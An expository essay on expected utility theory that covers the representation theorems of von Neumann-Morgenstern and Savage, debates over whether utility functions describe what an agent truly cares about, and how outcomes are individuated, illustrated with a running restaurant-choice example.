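# Utility functions and what an agent actually cares about

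## What a utility function is and what the representation theorem proves

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes an agent prefers get higher numbers. When an option could lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the sum of their utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, an agent does or should prefer the option with the highest expected utility. Many writers also treat the function as a description of what the agent wants, values or ultimately cares about. Whether they are justified depends in part on what the mathematics proves, which is less than people often suppose.

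Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain. Economists such as Vilfredo Pareto came to doubt that any such quantity existed, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recounts in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, an observer learns the order of their preferences, but nothing in the choices makes tea worth twice as much as coffee. This seriously threatened the theory, which relies on average utilities. If only the order of the numbers is meaningful, they can be stretched in ways that keep that order but change which average is higher. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem by looking at choices people make under uncertainty. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar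 Morgenstern, presented a simpler version of the idea.

### The axioms and the theorem

Ruth is deciding where to have dinner. She can have pizza round the corner for certain, or she can walk across town to a Thai restaurant she likes better. The Thai restaurant takes no bookings, and if it is full, everything else will have closed and she will go home and eat toast. The three possible dinners are *outcomes*. A *lottery* is an option that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities. Walking across town is a lottery that gives Thai food with probability p and toast with probability 1 − p. Pizza for certain also counts as a lottery, with all the probability on one outcome. A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another. L ≽ M means that the agent ranks L at least as high as M, L ≻ M means that the agent ranks L strictly higher, and L ∼ M means that the agent is indifferent between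 them. The expression pL + (1 − p)M stands for a lottery that gives L with probability p and M otherwise.

The theorem concerns agents whose preferences over lotteries meet four conditions, the axioms.

- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The agent can rank any two lotteries, with ties allowed.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then there is some probability p for which pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between.
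- Independence: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p above zero. Mixing the same third thing into both options, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone.

Each of these axioms can be disputed. Completeness seems harmless when the choice is between dinners, but much less so when the stakes are high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that drains money from an agent whose preferences form a cycle. Continuity implies that an agent would accept some gamble involving even the most terrible outcome if the chance of that outcome were small enough. Many people reject this when asked whether they would risk death for ten dollars, but *Decision Theory*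 points out that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

Independence is the most criticized axiom. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Ruth's sister cooks for her. If it lands heads, Ruth eats at her sister's, and if it lands tails, she eats the meal she planned. If she prefers pizza to toast, independence requires her to plan on pizza, because the heads outcome is the same under both plans. The axiom is hard to deny in this example, yet in well-known experiments many people violate it and afterwards see nothing wrong with their choices.

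The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about the final probabilities of the outcomes, not about how many rounds of chance produced them. This assumption often goes unlisted, but Schwarz includes it as a fifth axiom, called reduction. The theorem depends on it more than it seems to, as von Neumann and Morgenstern knew.

What they proved, for a finite set of outcomes, is that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that

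L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ), the xs being the outcomes of L and the ps their probabilities. They also proved that any two functions which do this for the same agent differ only in their zero point and their unit. Results of this kind are called representation theorems.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. By continuity, the agent finds each outcome x exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The utility u(x) is defined as the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. In any lottery that gives outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, independence allows each outcome to be replaced by its matching best-or-worst lottery without changing how the agent ranks the whole. Reduction then turns the result into a single lottery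 between best and worst, in which the chance of the best outcome is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ), the expected utility of the original lottery. Independence also implies that the agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

None of this requires the agent to calculate anything, and the axioms don't mention pleasure, money or self-interest. They restrict the pattern of an agent's preferences but not their content, so an agent who wants only to relieve a stranger's pain can satisfy them as well as a miser can. Schwarz uses "utility" for everything that motivates an agent, including bodily cravings, moral commitments and the agent's idea of what kind of person to be, and warns against concluding from this that people pursue only their own welfare. That claim may be true of humans, but it would need evidence that the theorem doesn't provide.

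### Finding the numbers

Ruth ranks Thai food (A) over pizza (B) over toast (C). To find her utility function, start by setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. These two choices are arbitrary, like the decision to call the freezing point of water 0 and its boiling point 100. Then vary the chance of a table. At a 50 per cent chance she stays near home and has pizza; at 90 per cent she walks. Somewhere between there is a chance at which she does not mind either way, and suppose it is 0.7. Then pizza must have the same expected utility as the walk:

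u(B) = 0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(C) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The method also works for outcomes outside the original range. If Ruth is indifferent between Thai food for sure and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of her favourite banquet and a 50 per cent chance of toast, then the banquet has utility 2, because 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. If she is indifferent between toast for sure and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of Thai food and a 20 per cent chance of food poisoning, then food poisoning has utility −4, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.

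So far the numbers only record her answers, but we can also use them to predict answers she has not yet given. For example, she might be offered a choice between (i) an even chance of Thai food or pizza and (ii) a 90 per cent chance of Thai food with toast otherwise. The first has expected utility 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the second has 0.9. If she satisfies the axioms, she will take the second. If she takes the first, she has broken an axiom somewhere (or changed her mind since the first question), and no utility function of this kind fits all her answers.

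The zero point and unit of u are conventions. We can replace u with a new function v = au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, its expected utility changes from EU(L) to a × EU(L) + b. Since a is positive and both a and b are the same for every lottery, the ranking doesn't change. With a = 40 and b = 10, Ruth's dinners score 50, 38 and 10 instead of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the new numbers describe her preferences equally well.

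So a utility of zero does not mean indifference or worthlessness, and "twice the utility" means nothing. Temperature works the same way on everyday scales. 20 degrees Celsius is double 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios of *differences*, however, stay the same when the scale changes. The gap between Thai food and pizza is three sevenths of the gap between pizza and toast on both the first scale (0.3 against 0.7) and the second (12 against 28).

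Other rescalings change an agent's preferences over gambles, even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. Squaring Ruth's utilities gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which still puts Thai food above pizza above toast. But the walk with a 0.7 chance of a table now has an expected utility of 0.7, compared with 0.49 for pizza, although Ruth is indifferent between them. An arithmetical slip in Li's commentary (not in the computer-checked proof) shows that a small change is enough. With holiday utilities of 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for a remote village, Li rescales by a = 4 and b = 1 and lists 5, 3.5 and 1. The middle number should be 3.8. An agent with 3.5 would be indifferent between Rome and a gamble with a 62.5 per cent chance of Paris, instead of 70 per cent.

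In their book, von Neumann and Morgenstern state their axioms and then ask whether they have shown too much. People had long questioned whether anyone ought to value a gamble at its mathematical expectation, and here the expectation followed from a few innocent-looking postulates. They answered that they had "practically defined" numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". On this reading, utility is whatever number makes averaging valid. They also recognized that some people may enjoy or dislike the act of taking a chance, and that such a taste cannot be stated within these axioms without contradiction. They traced this most closely to the rule about successive rounds of chance, and thought that a more refined psychology might one day have to revisit it. Their analysis covered one person at a time and implied nothing about comparing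 the utilities of two people.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Ruth has a hunch about the chance of a table, but she is unlikely to know that it is 0.7. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His result is stronger than von Neumann and Morgenstern's because it derives the agent's probabilities as well as the utilities.

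Savage separates *states*, which are features of the world outside the agent's control (the restaurant is full, the restaurant has room), from *outcomes*, which are what the agent cares about. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state. Walking across town assigns toast to "full" and Thai food to "has room". Savage proved that if an agent's preferences over acts satisfy six axioms, then there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent ranks each act f by the sum of P(s) × u(f(s)) over all states s.

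Preferences between bets can reveal beliefs when the prize is held constant. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on a full restaurant, and who values the prize equally either way, must think rain more likely. Ramsey had already shown how to get exact figures. His method starts with a proposition the agent does not care about, say that the number of stars is even, for which the agent is indifferent about which side of the bet carries the better prize. The agent's credence (degree of belief) in that proposition must then be one half. This known probability can be used to measure the agent's utilities, which can then be used to measure every other credence. If Ruth's utilities are 1, 0.7 and 0, and she is indifferent between pizza and setting off across town with no information about tables, then her credence that there is room must be (0.7 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.7.

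Savage's additional result requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts nobody could perform, such as one that produces a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Schwarz doubts that anyone can seriously regard all of Savage's axioms as requirements of rationality. A rival theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker avoids the impossible acts but determines the probabilities and utilities less precisely.

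### Three uses of the theory

People put these results to three different uses, and the sentence "the agent maximises expected utility" changes its meaning from one to the next.

Read as a description, the sentence is a hypothesis about how agents behave. The economists Dekel and Lipman hold that the goal of descriptive economic theory is prediction and understanding, and by that standard an agent who keeps violating an axiom is evidence against the theory. The sentence can also be read as advice about how agents ought to choose, in which case a violation is the agent's mistake. Most philosophical work on decision theory is about how agents ought to choose.

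The third use is to define credence and utility. As Schwarz presents it, Ramsey proposed that an agent's credences and utilities are whatever functions make sense of the agent's preferences. An agent then has beliefs and desires, in the theory's sense, if its preferences fit such functions. Under this definition, an agent who obeys the axioms necessarily maximises expected utility, so it is not a discovery that it does. Kenny Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* contrasts this standard approach, which derives probability and utility from preference, with a "naive" one that takes probability and utility as given and derives advice from them.

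An argument goes wrong when it starts by treating the axioms as advice and ends by treating them as a description. For example, someone might say that a rational agent would obey the axioms, so this agent will pursue a fixed goal. That assumes this agent does obey the axioms. It also introduces the idea of a goal, which none of the axioms mention.

### From a representation to what the agent cares about

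The identification claim is that the utility function representing an agent's preferences describes what the agent actually cares about. It combines five steps, and an argument can fail at any of them.

1. *The agent has preferences with the required structure.* Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves conceded that a person may be unable to say which of two prospects is better, or that they are equally good. They thought that a theory without completeness was possible, with a list of numbers in place of a single one, and found it less satisfactory. An agent with gaps or cycles in its preferences does not have a utility function of the ordinary kind waiting to be found.

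2. *A function represents those preferences.* Given the axioms, this is the step that the theorem secures. But the theorem takes as its input a ranking of every possible mixture of outcomes, and real agents face a tiny fraction of those choices. Many different functions will fit a short record of actual choices. Asking about the rest can disturb the answers, because, as Schwarz observes, an agent offered a gamble between peace in Syria and the ability to play the piano would learn something very strange about the world from the offer.

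3. *That function is the right one.* Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, press this point hardest. A cash machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, and it is not one. Their second case is Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility. Suppose he acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty while somehow keeping all his old preferences. The theorem assigns him the same function as before, and it no longer describes his mind. "Representation is one thing, reality is another," as Meacham and Weisberg put it. One may reply that beliefs and desires cannot come apart from preferences in this way, but that is a thesis about minds, and it needs its own defence. When Schwarz sets out the argument from the axioms to expected utility maximisation, the thesis appears as a separate premise: "This function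 U is the agent's true utility function."

4. *The function's numbers track how much the agent cares.* Ruth's 0.7 could mean that she likes pizza nearly as much as Thai food. It could also mean that she likes pizza only moderately and hates walking across town on a gamble. Both versions of Ruth give the same answers and get the same function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought such answers a plausible basis for comparing the sizes of two preferences, but noted that they had postulated only an ability to say which of two prospects is preferable, and no direct sense of *how much*.

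5. *The agent has reason to act on the function and to keep it.* Schwarz describes a person whose abusive partner has manipulated her into wanting, above all, to please him. Her preferences may be perfectly orderly, and a function may capture them exactly, while it remains plausible that she should want other things. Keeping a utility function over time raises a separate difficulty. The axioms govern preferences held at a single time, and von Neumann and Morgenstern deliberately placed all the events they considered at one standard moment, so as not to get entangled in preferences between different periods. Nothing in their theorem tells an agent to have the same utility function tomorrow.

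## Whether utility summarises preferences or explains them

On an evening when Ruth puts the chance of a table at 50 per cent, she stays near home and has pizza. Pizza has a utility of 0.7 and the walk has an expected utility of 0.5, but these numbers came from her preferences. If they only describe those preferences, it is hard to see how pizza's higher expected utility could explain why she chose it.

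Two disputes are easy to confuse. The first is whether preferences are patterns in what people choose or states of mind that lead people to choose as they do. The second is whether utility only describes preferences or helps to bring them about. The answers can be combined in different ways. For instance, someone might hold that Ruth's preference for Thai food over pizza is a real state of her mind, and that the utility figure of 0.7 only describes that preference.

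### Whether preferences are choices

Many economists think utility only summarises preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson analysed consumer demand starting from what people choose, and his approach grew into revealed preference theory. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict version in "The Case for Mindless Economics", which they circulated in 2005 and published in 2008. They treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms, and say a person prefers x to y if and only if they would choose x over y given the opportunity. Ken Binmore is another prominent defender of the choice-based reading. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, reviews the argument that followed Gul and Pesendorfer's paper.

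This reading fits *as-if* modelling, which Milton Friedman championed in the 1950s. An economist can model a shopper as if she were maximising a utility function without implying that she actually does so. Friedman compared this to predicting an expert billiards player's shots by assuming that the player works out the angles with formulas. He judged such models by whether their predictions came true.

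The obvious objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Ruth eats pizza near home instead of going out for Thai food, she may prefer pizza, or she may prefer Thai food but think the restaurant is full. Economists' own models in game theory also give players preferences over outcomes that no player can simply choose, because the outcomes depend partly on what the others do. People also make mistakes, and someone who takes decaf by accident has not revealed a preference for it.

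A defender of revealed preference can answer some of this by describing the options as the agent sees them, and by counting what the agent *would* choose as well as what they do choose. But the first move reintroduces the agent's beliefs, and the second relies on choices that nobody will ever observe.

Most philosophers who write about decision theory take preferences to be mental states, though they disagree about which ones. For Daniel Hausman, to prefer x to y is to judge x better after considering everything one regards as relevant, including moral commitments. On this view, completeness would require a person to have compared every pair of options they might ever face, which Hausman himself calls a "remarkable intellectual achievement". Erik Angner objects that economists in practice rarely treat preferences as anything so demanding.

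Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences and beliefs to electrons and electromagnetic fields. Physicists can't see these either, but accept them because their best theories need them. Dietrich and List argue that if the best theory of choice needs preferences, preferences are real too. Moscati replies that this makes things real by fiat, and that there is no agreed best theory. A rival tradition going back to Herbert Simon explains decisions by simple rules of thumb, without using preferences.

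Guala (2019) rejects both readings in *Preferences*. On his account, a preference is an agent's disposition to choose one thing over another in certain circumstances, given its beliefs. The causes of this disposition are mainly psychological in a person, but not in a committee, a jellyfish or a robot. Knowing about the disposition is useful even without knowing its causes, just as it is useful to know that a glass is fragile without knowing any chemistry.

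Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) is the most interesting recent defence of the choice-based reading because it accepts its opponents' main aim. People who take preferences to be mental usually want decision theory to explain choices in the everyday way, by citing beliefs and desires. Thoma argues that it can't do so directly, whatever preferences are. She imagines drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, with both in the house each day. Her flatmate can easily explain that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to keep her nerves down.

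A decision theorist who lists the outcomes as just "coffee" and "tea" will find the drinker's preferences inconsistent. To make them consistent, the theorist has to include the meeting and the caffeine in the outcomes, and probably also whether the milk is running low and whether the drinker is in a hurry. The theory's preferences are therefore between detailed bundles of circumstances. The flatmate explains the drinker's choice by her liking for coffee and her wish to stay calm. Saying that she preferred the bundle she chose leaves out what she liked about it.

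Thoma also doubts that people usually have any attitude to such bundles. Someone who makes coffee on an ordinary morning does so intentionally, for a reason, and perhaps rationally, without forming a view about the bundle of coffee, no meeting and leaving five minutes later. On the day of a meeting, the thought of the meeting might stop her from reaching for the coffee. Even if this is an unconscious weighing of reasons, Thoma sees no gain in supposing that the weighing produces a mental preference, which then produces a choice, when it could produce the choice directly. Leaving out the mechanism also lets economists use the same theory for careful planners, habitual shoppers, and rats and pigeons.

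Moscati agrees that keeping the psychology in a black box has benefits, but complains that Thoma says little about the costs. When people systematically break the axioms, the psychology is what we want to know about. That seems right, but it is no defence of the detailed bundles. If someone asks what Ruth cares about, the natural answer is something like good food and not wasting her evening. But her utility function assigns numbers to whole outcomes, and an observer has to work out from the pattern of numbers which features of the outcomes matter to her. This is true even if her preferences are mental states.

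### Whether utility does any explaining

An account of what preferences are doesn't settle what utility is. Constructivists about utility hold that preferences come first and that utility only describes their pattern. Realists hold that utility stands for something in the agent, such as strength of desire, that helps to explain the preferences. Lara Buchak, in the *Oxford Handbook* chapter *Decision Theory*, points out that this division combines two separate questions: whether preferences define utility or only help us to discover it, and whether utility is psychologically real. Functionalists agree with realists that utility is real, but say that its role in preference is at least part of what makes it utility.

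In an early version of utility theory, Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the satisfaction people get from money grows with the logarithm of their wealth, and that they should maximise their average satisfaction. Suppose someone with no other money can choose between $100 for certain and an even chance of $50 or $150. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.61, while the logarithms of 50 and 150 average about 4.46, so on Bernoulli's view taking the gamble is a mistake. A constructivist would say that a person who takes it may just have a different utility function, since there is no amount of satisfaction that they ought to maximise.

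The identification claim faces a problem on either view. If utility is built from preferences, "Ruth chose pizza because it had more expected utility" tells us only that she chose in line with her preferences. As advice, "maximise your expected utility" comes down to "have preferences that satisfy the axioms", which Buchak considers the only sensible way to state the norm if utility isn't real. If utility is instead a psychological quantity, the sentence about Ruth could explain her choice, and the advice could concern how her preferences ought to relate to her beliefs and desires. But then someone has to show that the quantity exists, which the representation theorem doesn't do, as Meacham and Weisberg argued with their case of Holmes and Moriarty.

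Constructivists can fairly reply that a pattern can explain a single choice by showing how it fits with others. The economist I. M. D. Little argued in 1949, in a passage Thoma quotes, that a map of England explains the terrain even though the mapmaker drew it from the terrain alone. Such an explanation is limited, but it does support predictions about gambles Ruth has never faced.

They can also defend the advice. Suppose Ruth is sure of her answers to a few simple questions but baffled by a complicated gamble. She can calculate her utilities from the simple answers and use them to find the only ranking of the gamble that fits those answers. She doesn't need to find a feeling of size 0.7 by introspection, and Buchak notes that it isn't clear people can find such numbers that way.

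This supports half of Okasha's conclusion in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015), that we need the behavioural reading to say how people ought to choose, but the mentalistic reading is better for describing how they do choose. Still, the advice is limited, because if the calculated ranking appals Ruth, she can change one of her simple answers instead of accepting it, and either way she satisfies the axioms. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* is suitably cautious in saying that, if utility merely measures preference revealed by choice, an agent can use the theory as a guide "at least to a certain extent".

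Thoma disputes the other half of Okasha's verdict. She argues that even if utility is psychologically real, the utilities in a decision-theoretic model attach to the same detailed bundles as the preferences, so citing them doesn't reveal what the agent liked about the tea. She grants that where people have such states, seeing how their preferences come from them may teach us something, but she doubts that this justifies restricting the theory to those cases.

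The best reply for a realist is to stop using the theorem to prove that utility exists. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, distinguishes justifying claims about rational belief and desire from measuring how strong those beliefs and desires are. A thermometer doesn't prove that temperature exists, but it measures temperature once we have other reasons to believe in it. A realist can likewise appeal to psychology or neural evidence for the existence of desires and use the theorem only to measure them. I think a realist should claim no more than this. But a measuring instrument ought to give one reading, and preferences are compatible with many.

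### One set of choices, several minds

The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed this for beliefs in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000). On the evening when Ruth is indifferent between the walk and pizza, she gives a 0.7 chance that the restaurant has room. Zynda replaces each probability p with 9p + 1. Ruth's credence that there is room becomes 7.3, her credence that the restaurant is full becomes 3.7, and certainty becomes 10. These numbers break the laws of probability, since 7.3 and 3.7 add up to 11 rather than 10.

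The rule for combining them with utilities has to change as well. For each possibility, the utility is multiplied by the new credence and then subtracted once, and the results are added to give the option's score. The walk scores (7.3 × 1 − 1) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 6.3. Pizza, which she gets whether or not there is room, scores (7.3 × 0.7 − 0.7) + (3.7 × 0.7 − 0.7) = 6.3, so she is still indifferent. Every option's score is nine times its old expected utility, so the ranking never changes. Her preferences point to probabilistic beliefs only if we already assume that she combines beliefs and utilities in the usual way.

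We can do the same thing to utilities. Let v = e^u, where e is about 2.718, so that Thai food, pizza and toast get 2.72, 2.01 and 1 in place of 1, 0.7 and 0. We then replace the average with a probability-weighted geometric mean, raising each outcome's v to the power of its probability and multiplying the results.

| Option | Average of u | Geometric mean of v | Ordinary average of v |
|---|---|---|---|
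| 90% Thai food, 10% toast | 0.90 | 2.46 | 2.55 |
| 50% Thai food, 50% pizza | 0.85 | 2.34 | 2.37 |
| Pizza for certain | 0.70 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 60% Thai food, 40% toast | 0.60 | 1.82 | 2.03 |

The first two columns will always rank the options identically, because the geometric mean of v is e raised to the power of the expected utility. The last column puts the 60 per cent gamble above pizza, so v works only with the geometric mean. This is consistent with the theorem, whose uniqueness result assumes ordinary averaging. But pizza is 70 per cent of the way from toast to Thai food on u and 59 per cent on v, and no choice Ruth makes could show which is right.

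A third example changes beliefs and utilities together. Suppose Ruth thinks the restaurant is as likely to have room as to be full. A rival model gives her a credence of 1/4 that it has room and 3/4 that it is full. To compensate, it multiplies all her utilities by 2 if there is room and by 2/3 if there isn't. For comparison, suppose also that a friend will cook her Thai food if the restaurant is full, but leave her with toast if it has room.

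| Option | If there is room | If it is full | Credences 1/2 and 1/2 | Credences 1/4 and 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Thai food | Toast | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5 | 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0 = 0.5 |
| Pizza | Pizza | Pizza | 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.7 | 1/4 × 1.4 + 3/4 × 0.467 = 0.7 |
| Friend's offer | Toast | Thai food | 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 | 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 0.667 = 0.5 |

On the rival model, Ruth thinks the restaurant is probably full, but what she eats matters three times as much to her if it has room as it does if it's full. Perhaps a bad dinner bothers her more when she could have had a good one. Economists and statisticians call this *state-dependent utility*, because the value of an outcome varies with the state of the world in which it occurs. A rival model can be built from almost any new credences by multiplying the utilities in each state by the old credence divided by the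 new one.

Savage's method of inferring beliefs from bets cannot solve this problem. Ruth's indifference between the walk and her friend's offer suggests that she finds the two states equally likely only if Thai food is worth as much to her in both. Savage's probability function is unique only under that assumption.

### When two models say the same thing

Perhaps some of these models differ only in notation. Elliott (2026), in the draft paper *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, proposes a way to tell. For constructivists the matter is simple. If the numbers only describe preferences, then any two models that yield the same preferences say the same thing. So a constructivist can't treat it as a further fact about Ruth whether she thinks the restaurant is probably full or gives it even odds. Realists can, but they have to decide which differences between models are real. Elliott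 describes three kinds of realism about credences:

| View | Models that say the same thing as the standard one |
|---|---|
| Numerical realism | None |
| Scalar realism | Credences all multiplied by a constant, such as 10p |
| Structural realism | Also 9p + 1 and 10^p, with the rule changed to match |
| Constructivism | All of these, and also models with altered risk attitudes or state-dependent utilities |

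Numerical realists think that at most one set of numbers correctly represents an agent's credences. Alan Hájek replied to Zynda that a non-additive measure is not a probability function, and Elliott thinks this reply assumes numerical realism. Elliott accepts Hájek's point about measures but argues that credences are states of a person, not functions, and that different numbers can represent the same state. Scalar realists think the choice of unit is a convention for credences, as most people already accept it is for utilities. Multiplying every credence by 10 doesn't change the ranking of options.

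Elliott goes further, using an analogy with length. Rods of one and two metres, laid end to end, measure three metres. We could instead record a length of m metres as 10^m, so that the two rods and their total become 10, 100 and 1,000, and multiply where we used to add. The rods would be the same, but some physical laws would need rewriting. Under Hooke's law, for example, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance stretched. An unstretched spring would now have an extension of 1, so the old formula would wrongly give it a force. Rewritten to fit the new numbers, the law would have the same content as before.

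Structural realism applies this to the mind. Elliott treats beliefs and desires as independent causes that together determine preferences, so any permissible beliefs can go with any permissible desires. Two theories have the same structure if both keep this arrangement and a one-to-one rule converts each number in one theory into its counterpart in the other without changing the resulting preferences. Each counterpart may depend only on the number it replaces.

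Zynda's example passes the test, because a credence of 0.7 always becomes 7.3. Elliott's own examples of this kind leave utilities unchanged, but the test also allows us to transform them, and v = e^u passes for the same reason. The disagreement over whether pizza lies 70 or 59 per cent of the way to Thai food is then only apparent. Under the geometric rule, squaring every v leaves the ranking of options unchanged but moves pizza from 59 to 48 per cent, so percentages measured on v have no meaning. Measured on the logarithm of v, pizza stays at 70 per cent.

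The state-dependent model fails the test. Pizza's utility of 0.7 becomes 1.4 if there is room and 0.467 if there isn't, and no function of 0.7 alone can give both values. So for a structural realist, this model is a different account of Ruth's mind.

Attitudes to risk are a harder case. Suppose Ruth's credence that there is room is 0.49, but she is bold and weights the better outcome by the square root of her credence in it. That weight is 0.7, so she chooses as before. On the usual reading, her psychology is different because she now has a taste for risk. Elliott allows another reading, on which the 0.49 and the boldness together describe in more detail what 0.7 described. Even then, the 0.49 alone doesn't represent the same credence as 0.7.

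Zynda had also considered treating several sets of numbers as representations of the same beliefs, but thought that only the properties shared by every set could then be real. That seems to leave little more than an ordering of events from less to more likely. Elliott answers that, by the same reasoning, we would learn nothing about rods by adding their lengths in metres, because the numbers on the 10^m scale don't add when rods are laid end to end.

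Elliott's test is a good account of what realists should be committed to, and it removes some of the apparent arbitrariness in the theorem, but it isn't evidence that realism is true. Structural realism assumes that beliefs and desires exist independently of preferences and help to cause them, and a person whose desires shaped their beliefs would not fit it neatly. We also can't use the test to determine which of two different structures Ruth has.

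### How much of "what the agent cares about" survives

If preferences are choices and utility only describes them, the identification claim is true but uninformative. "Ruth cares more about Thai food than pizza" then means only that she would choose Thai food over pizza. It doesn't imply that she would enjoy the meal or be sorry to miss it, and anyone who draws such conclusions from her utility function must also assume something about how her choices relate to her feelings.

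If preferences are mental states and utility is still only a description, Ruth's ranking, including her ranking of gambles, is a fact about her mind. The utility function summarises that ranking accurately but can't explain it. An explanation would have to cite whatever she likes about the food or dislikes about the walk.

Realism is the only one of these views on which the function could describe what lies behind Ruth's preferences, and it needs the most evidence. Her preferences between dinners don't show whether she gives the restaurant even odds of having a table or thinks it is probably full, so a realist would need to look elsewhere. One could ask her how likely she thinks a table is, or see whether she is surprised to get one. Her answers might be unreliable, but they would still be evidence of what she believes.

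## What the function ranges over

Ruth's utility function has three entries, for Thai food, pizza and toast. Whoever described her choice, not Ruth, decided to treat the dinners as the outcomes and left out the weather on the walk and the company at the table. If she cares about those things, her choices between dinners will look as inconsistent as those of the coffee drinker in Thoma's example. A utility function can represent what an agent cares about only once someone has decided what counts as an outcome, and the axioms don't determine what should count.

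### One treat and two children

A parent has one indivisible treat and two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. The example goes back to Peter Diamond in 1967 and to Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989).

Call the outcomes D (the daughter gets the treat) and S (the son gets it). Since D ∼ S, independence implies that replacing half of D with S makes no difference, so ½D + ½S ∼ D. The toss must then be as good as giving the treat to the daughter, but this parent thinks it is better. No choice of utilities for D and S can represent that preference. If both have a utility of 10, the toss has an expected utility of 10, and in general an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers.

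It is hard to believe the parent is making a mistake. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements that people get a fair chance conflict with the independence axiom. Five leading economic theories of fairness look only at how much each person ends up with. When economists extend them to lotteries in the usual way, the theories leave out the value of a fair chance.

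The conflict disappears if the outcomes include how the child came to get the treat. If "the daughter gets it after a fair toss" and "the son gets it after a fair toss" each have a utility of 11, and each outcome in which the parent just hands it over has a utility of 10, then the toss has an expected utility of 11 and the parent's unchanged preferences satisfy independence. This also explains why the parent won't toss again if the daughter wins, even if the son points out that the parent prefers tossing to giving. The daughter's getting the treat after a fair toss already has a utility of 11, so a second toss would add nothing.

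The new outcomes are odd, however, because the theorem requires a ranking of every lottery, including one that gives "the daughter gets it after a fair toss" with certainty. That lottery is impossible, since a toss that the daughter is certain to win isn't fair. The parent has to rank it anyway, much as Savage's agents have to rank acts that nobody could perform.

One might also resist the redescription and say that the parent values the toss itself, whichever way it lands, and so cares about something that a list of final outcomes leaves out. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) asks whether attitudes to uncertain prospects are among an agent's ends or only reflect what the prospects may lead to. If they are among its ends, according to the paper, we can't show that the agent is irrational by pointing out that these attitudes leave it badly off by its own standards.

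### How fine the descriptions may be

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses an example of Amartya Sen's in which redescribing the options seems plainly right. A guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit, and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes a small apple over a big one because taking the big one would be rude. These choices form a cycle only if the descriptions of the options leave out the rudeness.

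Maurice, a character of the philosopher John Broome's, is more troublesome. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. He explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward. So he distinguishes two ways of staying at home, and ranks them like this:

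home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering.

Now his preferences are transitive. But anyone with cyclic preferences could draw similar distinctions, and if they all count, transitivity never rules out any preferences. Broome raised this worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991).

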